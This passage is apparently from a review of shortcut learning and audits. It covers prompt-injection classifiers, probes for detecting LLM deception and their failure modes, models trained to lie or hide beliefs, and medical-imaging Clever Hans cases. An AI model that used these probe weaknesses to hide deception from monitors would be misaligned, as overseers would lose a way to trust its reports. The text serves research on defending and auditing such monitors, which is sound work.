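In the usual test, every dataset contributed prompts to both training and testing, and the classifier ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.996. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin held out each dataset in turn, trained the classifier on the rest, and tested it on the held-out one. The AUROC fell to 0.912, so the share of malicious-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron test emails when its training data included other Enron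 emails, and 17.4% when it included none.

Classifiers based on three other language models lost between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Results on a single dataset could differ even more between models. In one collection of attacks on AI agents, a classifier using one language model's activations detected 98.9% of the attacks, while a classifier using another's detected none.

### How much of a feature's weight survives

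To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin trained another classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder. If w is a feature's weight after training on all the datasets, and w₋ᵢ is its weight when dataset i is missing, the feature's retention is

r = smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i

For example, a weight of 2.0 that falls to 1.8 without one dataset and to 0.1 without another has a retention of 0.05. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts for one language model, and 44% were shortcuts for a larger one. For the first model, the share ranges from 14% to 56% for cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7.

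Six of the 14 shortcuts were clearly more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a check that only compared activity would have approved them. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. A standard way to explain why a prompt was flagged is to multiply each feature's strength by its weight. This can correctly attribute much of the score to such a feature without showing that nearly all of the feature's weight came from one dataset.

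Fomin therefore proposed multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention as well. This changed the list of the 20 most important features for 981 of 1,000 prompts, but nobody has tested whether people find the new lists more useful. Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack may lose its weight when that dataset is left out.

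Deleting the 14 shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the drop on new datasets. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. But removing the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the dataset made the malicious-prompt classifier slightly worse on new datasets, apparently because some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to detect attacks.

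### False alarms of deception probes

Researchers also train probes on a language model's activations to detect when the model is lying or deceiving someone. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that such probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found an error in how the released code set the threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

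In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of these probes only on answers the researchers considered honest. In one test, the language model played an actor rehearsing a student's excuse about a grandmother's surgery. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of such rehearsed lines, sarcastic remarks and answers in a game of "wrong answers only", but less than 36% of paraphrases and translations of deceptive dialogue. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other only 4%.

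These are false alarms if the probe is meant to detect an intent to deceive. But a sarcastic answer is still literally false, so a probe for false statements could reasonably flag it. The test shows that a high score from these probes doesn't reliably indicate deception, but it doesn't show what they detect instead.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the feature by separating things that usually occur together. They had language models answer factual questions either as a normal assistant or as a character such as a flat-earther. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested distinguished the true answers from the false ones well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. But the instruction to play a character appeared only with the false answers. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same instruction, one probe fell from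 0.90 to 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

In another test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and give its answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer followed the formatting instruction. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance on this dataset, and the exception had ranked answers backward in another test. The probes had evidently learned to associate truth with following instructions. A new probe, trained partly on false answers that followed instructions, scored 1.00 on this dataset and 0.98 on the characters' answers.

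*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar effect of the training data. Probes trained only on cases where the model complied scored near zero on deceptive answers. Probes trained on both kinds of case scored 1.00.

A probe with an excellent AUROC can also perform poorly at the highest scores. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the positive cases with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns in a conversation, but only 18.9% with a threshold that flagged 1%. The stricter threshold halved the false alarms but lost two thirds of the correct detections, so flagging only the most extreme scores was less reliable, with a third fewer correct detections per false alarm.

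### Why labeled examples of deception are scarce

To measure false alarms, researchers need examples they know to be honest or deceptive. No test can settle what a language model believes or intends the way a biopsy can settle whether a mole is a melanoma. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes three ways such examples can be mislabeled.

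A false answer may be a learned reflex. If developers train a model to answer incorrectly whenever the user is called Alice, the model may just respond to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model may also treat the test as fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to play a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the president, it wrote its lie with stage directions, like a scene in a novel. Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, the researchers found it very hard to stop Gemini from claiming to be Qwen. This claim is a lie only if Gemini still believed it was Gemini.

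Training a model to lie doesn't fully solve the problem, since the model may come to believe the false statement or merely learn to repeat it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence of the supposed beliefs in most of them. They then trained 13 new models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One reasoned that the user was female and used feminine grammar in a French translation, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Three detectors that did not read the reasoning had median balanced accuracies between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 when the researchers prompted the original models to lie.

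Labeling is easier when the target is narrower. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts labeled for statements that contradict facts the model had already seen. Their definition deliberately excludes statements that are true but misleading, and an estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong. They also trained probes that distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

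## Audits that found a classifier using the wrong feature

In an audit, researchers try to find out which features a classifier relies on after it has done well on test data. Nobody deliberately added a spurious feature to the data, so they need several kinds of evidence to be confident in the answer.

When a classifier gets the right answers from a spurious feature, researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language and do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that a careful examination found Hans was reacting to subtle facial expressions of the people asking the questions, and could not answer without seeing a face. This came to light only when the conditions changed, because Hans would have kept answering the same people correctly.

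### A source tag on pictures of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) audited two classifiers trained to recognize 20 kinds of object in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. Both recognized horses in the test photographs very well.

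The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to make heatmaps, which are attribution maps drawn in color. For a photograph of a horse and rider, the network's heatmap highlighted both. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, while other photographs generally did not. No one had noticed the pattern because people rarely look through thousands of training images one by one.

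The experiments with planted tags showed that a map can highlight a tag the classifier ignores, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's response. The same cut hardly changed the network's response, so it had not made the horses hard to recognize. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labeled "car", the classifier changed its answer to "horse".

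The edits are strong evidence that the classifier used the tag, but the tag doesn't explain every high score for "horse". Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier must have used something else to recognize those.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them into groups:

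1. The software makes a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse photographs.
2. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. It groups similar heatmaps using spectral clustering.
4. It estimates how many distinct groups there are, and a person inspects them.

Spectral clustering links similar heatmaps and calculates numbers called eigenvalues from the links. If there are k groups with no links between them, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. For example, four heatmaps linked in two separate pairs, with links of strength 1, have eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes these to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The large jump from 0.1 to 2, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups.

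For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. In one, the heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, wooden hurdles and other things common at riding events. In the other two, they highlighted the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. SpRAy groups heatmaps by where they are bright, so one feature can produce two groups if it appears in different places. Two features in the same place could likewise end up in one group.

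SpRAy also found a flaw in the deep network, which had passed the test with the tag. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the others at the edges. For airplanes, the padding was mostly uniform blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an airplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

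The method is only partly automated. According to *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), the original researchers read the group structure from the eigenvalues by hand, and the extended version still produces a plot for people to inspect. A person also has to decide whether a feature is acceptable. In another audit by Lapuschkin and colleagues, a network got very high scores in a pinball video game without using the flippers, by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over a scoring switch. This is a sensible way to maximize the score there, but a real pinball machine would stop the game after a few strong nudges.

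### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, several groups reported that networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what they learned.

Many of the earlier networks were trained on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicts the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues built such a dataset. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital.

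A second dataset seemed less likely to contain shortcuts because all its images came from the region of Valencia in Spain. It drew on collections of 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays. But the negative images came from a single hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period.

The networks performed well on new X-rays from the dataset they had trained on, but those trained on the first dataset lost half their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the other dataset, so drawing all the images from one region had not solved the problem.

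A fall in accuracy can have causes other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Simpler models, which might have learned fewer accidental details, did no better on the external images. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently. X-rays in publications probably tend to show visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The fall in performance remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

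### Maps, generated images and edits

To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues first made attribution maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The baselines were X-rays without COVID-19 from the training data. When they used X-rays from the other dataset instead, the maps were similar for the images they checked.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 would appear. They also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters or symbols that mark the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the two sources. Other highlighted areas included arrows drawn on the published images, the image edges and the outline of the heart. In one positive X-ray, the map highlighted only the diaphragm, which radiologists don't normally examine for signs of the disease.

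The second method generated counterfactual images. DeGrave and colleagues trained one network, G, to make negative X-rays look positive and another, F, to do the reverse. Two further networks tried to tell the altered images from real ones, which pushed G and F to make them realistic. To stop G and F from replacing the patient with a different one, training also penalized

‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

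where x is a negative X-ray, y is a positive one, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel differences. The penalty is small if an X-ray changed in one direction and then back again looks like the original.

To make an X-ray look positive, the generator made the lungs more opaque, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19. But it also often added or removed laterality markers, and it changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, but because many things had changed at once, this test could not show how much the markers contributed. The generators had also learned from the X-rays, not from the classifiers, so their changes show what a classifier could use rather than what it does use.

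DeGrave and colleagues tested whether a COVID-19 classifier relied on laterality markers by swapping the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap raised the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about a million and lowered the positive image's odds by a factor of about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more.

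The shoulders also tended to be at the very top of the positive X-rays and slightly lower in the negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised the classifier's odds for a positive result by a factor of about 700, again a larger increase than all but four of 1,000 random patches produced.

These factors come from individual images, so they don't measure how often a marker determined the diagnosis. Even a millionfold increase in the odds may not change the classification. For example, odds of one to a billion would become one to a thousand.

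The case is convincing because it combines several methods. The external test showed that some of the networks' performance did not carry over to outside data, the maps and generated images suggested which features might be responsible, and the edits confirmed that two of those features affected the score. The maps alone could have been misleading, but it would have been hard to choose the edits without them.

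### Shortcuts that also work in a new hospital

A network that performs well in a new hospital may still be using a shortcut that also exists there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction the X-rays had passed through the chest (front to back or back to front) in both internal and external images. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both datasets, or hospitals more often use one direction for patients with the disease, a classifier can use these patterns to gain accuracy without detecting anything in the lungs. Some differences in how patients were positioned also occurred in both datasets.

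The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. They reasoned that half of it disappeared in the external test and that part of the rest probably came from shared shortcuts. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much the COVID-19 classifiers relied on sex or direction, so nobody can calculate the genuine share from these results.

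The audit also helps explain why a systematic review a year after the pandemic began found a lack of models fit for clinical use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* attributes this lack largely to shortcuts such as patient positioning and text on the images.

### Noise or diffraction peaks

An audit can compare two networks with similar accuracy even when all the data come from one laboratory, which rules out an external test. In October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published such a comparison in *Communications Materials*. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026) describes the results.

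The networks had to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures, alpha and beta, in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction images. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, which produces peaks called Bragg reflections. The positions and strengths of these peaks depend on how the atoms are arranged.

Mehdi and colleagues trained two networks on the same 250 experimental images. One had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, the other on both photographs and simulated diffraction images. They achieved similarly high accuracy, but robustness tests and attention maps indicated that the network pretrained only on photographs relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied mainly on the Bragg reflections.

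The second network seems to have learned which parts of an image to use from simulated images, before it was trained on the small experimental set. With only two networks, it is hard to know how reliably this would work. The background could help with prediction if it changed with the composition of these particular samples, but that relationship might not hold with a different detector or way of preparing the samples.

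*Explainable machine learning for diffraction patterns* reported a similar finding beyond this alloy. Its network, trained to sort useful diffraction images from useless ones, encoded both the peaks and the background.

Even when a network relies on the peaks, it can be unclear which of them matter. *SPEAR* (Raghavan, Pratiush and colleagues, 2026) points out that many peaks shift together when a material's composition changes. SHAP may then divide the credit among several peaks, although only one is physically connected with the property of interest. In the networks that Raghavan and colleagues studied, attention weights, which determine how much each part of a pattern contributes, tended to be higher for the strongest peaks for no physical reason.

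The researchers adjusted training so that the weights were smoother and the network could learn how narrowly to focus. They tested the adjusted network by having it predict the position of a particular peak that was not the strongest, so they knew which part of the pattern it should use. It emphasized the relevant features rather than the most intense ones. When they had it predict how well a material conducts heat, it emphasized another peak. They went back to their earlier analysis and found that this peak's position correlated with a distortion of the crystal and with heat conduction.

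### Anomaly detectors can be wrong for their own reasons

The classifiers above learned shortcuts that correlated with the labels, but many anomaly detectors learn only from normal examples, without labels to distinguish them from anomalies. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) audited three such detectors in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* and found that they too could flag the right images for the wrong reasons.

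Kernel density estimation compares an image x with every normal example xⱼ:

score = −(1/γ) × log Σⱼ exp(−γ × ‖x − xⱼ‖²)

For large γ, this is close to the squared distance to the nearest normal example. The second detector, an autoencoder, compresses the image and rebuilds it as r(x). It learns to rebuild normal images well, and its score is the squared error ‖x − r(x)‖². The third, a deep one-class model, computes features φ(x) that are close to zero for normal images, and its score is ‖φ(x)‖².

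Kauffmann and colleagues rewrote all three as networks with up to three layers, which extract features, calculate distances and combine the distances into one score. They could then pass the score backward to the pixels, much as layer-wise relevance propagation does. In the distance layer, each number's share of the score is proportional to its squared difference from the normal value. If an autoencoder's reconstruction is off by 0.8 at one pixel and 0.2 at another, the pixels contribute 0.64 and 0.04 to the score.

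The researchers used photographs of products and materials in which people had marked the faulty pixels. They measured how well each detector ranked faulty items above normal ones (AUROC) and how closely its attribution maps matched the marked pixels (cosine similarity, where 100 is a perfect match). The Clever Hans score is the difference between these two measures. The table gives three of the highest scores, with an example of what the maps highlighted.

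| Detector | Item | AUROC | Map match | Clever Hans score | Actual fault | Highlighted instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 | Small holes | Wood grain |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 | Dirt in the center | Fine details near the rim |
| Deep one-class | Zipper | 92.4 | 17.5 | 74.9 | Open zipper | Edge of the fabric |

Kauffmann and colleagues trace these errors to the structure of the detectors. An image has so many pixels that its distances to different normal examples are all fairly similar. The kernel density score then behaves like

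score ≈ ‖x − x̄‖² + constant

where x̄ is the average of the normal images. The grain differs from one piece of wood to the next, so it mostly disappears in the average. Even normal grain therefore counts as a large deviation, and collecting more normal examples does not correct this.

But the Clever Hans score may exaggerate the problem. Suppose that the grain adds 10 to the score of every piece of wood and that holes add 1 to the score of each faulty piece. A map of a faulty piece would attribute ten elevenths of the score to the grain, but only the holes would affect the ranking. If the grain's contribution instead varied by more than 1 between pieces, it could push a normal piece above a faulty one. To tell whether the grain affects the ranking, an analyst would have to compare the contributions across normal and faulty pieces, because a map of one piece doesn't show how they vary.

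Every detector in the study had this kind of problem, but with different items. Combining the detectors reduced the problem and improved the results, presumably because their errors partly canceled out. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examines the same question for models trained without labels more generally.

### Auditing the data before training

Researchers can also check data for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a network on it. Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues there and at the US Food and Drug Administration developed a tool called G-AUDIT to do this. Unberath told The Jerusalem Post, in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026), that developers have "zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction".

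Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain that an attribute such as the clinic or the patient's age must meet two conditions to serve as a shortcut. It has to provide information about the label, which they call utility, and a network has to be able to infer it from the image or text, which they call detectability. They tested the tool on 25,331 images of skin lesions, labeled as malignant or benign:

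| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size carry the most risk. They are medically unrelated to cancer but can indicate which clinic or camera an image came from. The researchers had resized and cropped all the images to the same resolution, but a network could still infer the original size. Skin color was fairly easy to detect but gave almost no information about the diagnosis in this collection. Age was informative but hard to infer from a lesion.

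Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much harm a shortcut could do by adding an artificial attribute with the same utility and measuring how much worse a network performed when that attribute became unreliable. In the worst case, the AUROC fell by about 0.2 for the riskiest attributes. This drop indicates possible harm, since auditing the data can't show whether a particular network will use image size.

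Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) tested the approach earlier in *Data AUDIT*, checking its predictions against hundreds of trained models. They reported that the approach reliably identified nearly invisible artifacts that had biased the models.

G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In two of three tasks using doctors' notes labeled for stigmatizing language, the medical specialty provided more information about the label than the patient's race or sex did. But the specialty can also reveal race or sex, since all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black. In intensive care records, some of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements. A missing temperature can reveal something about how the staff treated a patient, but not what the patient's temperature was.

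Low utility does not make an attribute harmless for every image. A standard way to measure the information that an attribute A gives about a label Y is mutual information:

I(A; Y) = Σ p(a, y) × log₂[p(a, y) / (p(a) × p(y))]

In the earlier example with 1,000 skin images, a ruler raised the probability of cancer from 10% to 22%. The mutual information between the ruler and the diagnosis is only about 0.006 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for an attribute that always reveals the diagnosis. This is low partly because mutual information averages over all the images, and only 58 of them contain a ruler. The ruler could still have a large effect on the classifier's score for those 58.

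The tool can examine only recorded attributes, and nobody had recorded the tags on the horse photographs. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would automatically find shortcuts that other researchers discovered by hand, such as watermarks on X-rays, but it can do this only if the data records the watermarks or something correlated with them.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check X-ray datasets for shortcuts in certain visual properties. The researchers trained networks, called shortcut detectives, that each respond to one property, such as sharpness. If such a network can tell a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the property is a possible shortcut. With these networks, the researchers found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays put together by computer scientists,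 but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts, such as differences in laterality markers.

### Why a clean audit can't rule out another shortcut

An audit can show that a classifier uses a particular spurious feature, but not that it uses no others, because each method misses some kinds of features. SpRAy, for example, can separate a tag in the corner from the horse, but it may not separate two features of the horse itself. If a classifier recognized horses partly by the sharpness of the photographs, the heatmaps might highlight the horses' outlines.

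Audits can also miss rare features. Suppose an auditor who would recognize any shortcut examines 300 randomly chosen images and finds none. If 1% of all images contained a shortcut, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that less than 1% of the images contain one, but in a set of a million images, that could still be thousands.

A random sample also contains few of the highest-scoring images, where spurious features that raise the score tend to be more common. So an auditor explaining outlier scores should examine high-scoring images separately and compare them with ordinary ones.

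Engineers can use an earlier audit to choose which spurious features to test when a new input gets an unusually high score. They can remove a tag, change the padding or replace a marker, then run the classifier again. If the score falls, the feature they changed is probably at least part of the cause. If the score stays high, that feature was not necessary for it, but the classifier may still be responding to a spurious feature that nobody has thought to test.

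## Audits of predictions from features no expert had noticed

People could recognize the source tag on the horse pictures as soon as a heatmap highlighted it. An audit is harder when a network succeeds at a task that specialists can't do, because nobody knows which features to suspect. In two closely studied cases, networks learned to predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina and self-reported race from an X-ray, and both remained accurate on new data.

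### Sex from a photograph of the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the optic disc, where the optic nerve exits; the blood vessels that spread out from the disc; and the fovea, a small pit that gives the sharpest vision. Doctors have looked at these structures since the mid-1800s without learning to tell men's eyes from women's.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on about 1.8 million retinal photographs of 284,335 people. The networks predicted the sex of 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, with an AUROC of 0.97, meaning they ranked 97% of man-woman pairs correctly. They had the same AUROC on 999 patients from EyePACS, a screening service for diabetic eye disease. About 90% of the UK Biobank group were white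 and most did not have diabetes, while most of the EyePACS group were Hispanic and had diabetes. But both sources had supplied training images, so neither test shows how well the networks would do in an unfamiliar clinic.

*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) came closer to such a test. The team trained a network on UK Biobank photographs, using software that requires no programming. The network correctly identified sex in 86.5% of later photographs from the same study (AUROC 0.93) and in 78.6% of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Most of the drop came from patients with damage at the fovea, for whom accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 85.4% for the others.

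Korot and colleagues take this as a sign that the fovea matters for the prediction. It may, but the network could also have done badly on diseased eyes because most of its training photographs showed healthy ones. The hospital's camera was a different model from the same manufacturer. Both datasets were British and anonymized, so the researchers couldn't rule out that some patients were in both.

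Another recording method gives better evidence that the feature lies in the eye. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to build cross-sections of the retina. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (2024) reports that Munk and colleagues predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.80 from fundus photographs, 0.84 from single OCT cross-sections and 0.90 from whole OCT volumes. A quirk of color photography can't explain the OCT results. The UK Biobank photographs also all came from one camera model, so there are few ways the recording could differ between men and women.

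### From heatmaps to measurements

Poplin and colleagues asked three ophthalmologists what their heatmaps highlighted, without telling them which prediction each map explained. For sex, the doctors agreed on the optic disc in 78% of the maps and on blood vessels in 71%. The maps came from smaller networks trained separately, so they may not describe the network that scored 0.97. The maps also don't show what is different about a highlighted vessel.

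Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used explanations only as a source of hypotheses:

1. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUROC was 0.66 and 0.73 on test images from its two sources.
2. They studied Guided GradCAM maps and feature visualizations, and wrote down 14 measurable differences that these suggested.
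3. They measured the differences on 100 new photographs.
4. They retested nine promising ones on another 400, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for the number of tests.

When the program changed a photograph so that the network would score it as more male, thick tubes resembling blood vessels appeared and the optic disc became more prominent. These changes led to the hypotheses that men have more extensive vessels and a larger, brighter, sharper disc.

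Both kinds of explanation can be badly misleading. The design allows for this by testing hypotheses on new photographs, where a hypothesis based on a misleading picture would usually fail. The table gives the difference between men and women in standard deviations.

| Measurement | 100 photographs | 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
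| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter near the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter near the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |

Among the confirmed differences, men had more vessels and a darker area around the disc. Every difference was smaller in the second test, as expected after selection. With 100 photographs, a difference had to be about a third of a standard deviation to be significant, so a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations could pass only if chance exaggerated it. If Delavari and colleagues had stopped after the third step, they would have reported nine differences, including four they could not confirm.

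The evidence is stronger for some of the five than for others. The corrected p-values for vessel length and for coverage of the upper quarter were 0.045 and 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The 500 photographs seem to come from 367 patients, but the tests treated them as independent, which would make the p-values somewhat too small. The evidence is stronger for the numbers of nodes and branches, which had p-values of about 0.015.

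These tests show that men's and women's eyes differ, but not that the network uses the differences. Researchers could check that by editing the vessels in a photograph. The differences are also too small to explain the best results, so most of what the best networks use is still unidentified. A random man has more nodes than a random woman only about 58% of the time. Even if all five measurements were independent and normally distributed, combining them would identify the man in about 65% of such pairs, compared with the 97% that Poplin and colleagues achieved.

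### Teaching people to see it

Delavari and colleagues then showed pairs of photographs to 26 ophthalmologists and asked which eye belonged to a man. The doctors were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing, and 65.9% of the time after about 15 minutes of training. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal images improved from 52.0% to 66.2%, so the doctors' experience gave them no advantage.

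A person's accuracy on a test with pairs is directly comparable to a network's AUROC, and the participants did about as well as the small network that had inspired the hypotheses. But their training included 50 practice pairs with feedback as well as a presentation on the new features. No comparison group practiced without the presentation, so some of the improvement may come from cues that people picked up on their own.

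Either way, people could learn to see part of a difference that no expert had noticed, whereas they hardly respond to the non-robust features in adversarial examples, even in direct comparisons. An outlier score that puzzles a specialist may depend on a visible feature that nobody has had a reason to measure.

### Race from X-rays

Researchers have found no comparable list of features in the second case. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social rather than biological category. They used three collections of more than 200,000 chest X-rays each: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and one from Emory University in Atlanta.

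Networks recognized Black patients with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they had trained on, and 0.96 to 0.98 on patients from the other two collections. The lowest result in these external tests was 0.91, for Asian patients. Separate networks also predicted race from chest CT scans, X-rays of the neck and hand, and mammograms, usually less accurately. Radiologists had generally assumed that predicting race from such images was almost impossible.

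Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible explanations by training simple models on the suspected variables alone, or by taking the suspected information away from the image network:

| Information available | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays without the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |
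| X-rays with no recorded disease | 0.94 |

No recorded variable predicted nearly as well as the image networks, so none of them is the whole explanation. But body mass index is a poor substitute for the body shape visible in an image, and a network may use anatomical details that no hospital records. The AUROC was also only 0.75 when the researchers trained on data in which diseases were equally distributed, which fits the conclusion less well. Balancing can leave fewer training images, which might explain the drop, but differences in disease might also contribute.

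Networks trained on images filtered to remove broad shapes and keep only fine texture still performed well, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. The AUROC was above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, and performance was better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. The AUROC was 0.74 to 0.80 with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blur.

Attribution maps didn't help, because the information was spread across the image. After the researchers covered the areas that the maps highlighted, the AUROC was still at least 0.67. In most cases, a network given one ninth of the image did almost as well as one given all of it.

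### In the body or in the recording

Gichoya and colleagues thought it unlikely that the networks relied on how hospitals record images, since the predictions carried over between hospitals and two of the collections came from places that presumably treated all patients alike. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) casts doubt on that presumption. It reports that technical settings, such as the position from which the X-ray was taken, contributed a great deal to race detection.

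When patients can stand, hospitals usually X-ray them from back to front, but bedside machines X-ray from front to back. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 60.5% of the frontal X-rays in MIMIC-CXR were taken front to back with portable machines. If patients of one race get bedside X-rays more often, the direction of an X-ray helps predict the patient's race.

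Sutariya and Petersen also cite an experiment in which a model identified race from an image's histogram alone, which records how many pixels have each shade of gray but not where they are. This doesn't show what the model was detecting, because a difference in overall brightness could come from body tissue, which absorbs X-rays, or from the settings and software that turn the measurements into a picture.

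In their own experiment, Sutariya and Petersen changed the images before training. They trained networks to diagnose diseases using only frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, then trained a probe to predict race from the features those networks had learned. The probe's AUROC was 0.64 on new MIMIC-CXR patients and 0.62 on CheXpert. Both scores are far below the earlier results, partly because the probe could use only what the networks had learned for diagnosis.

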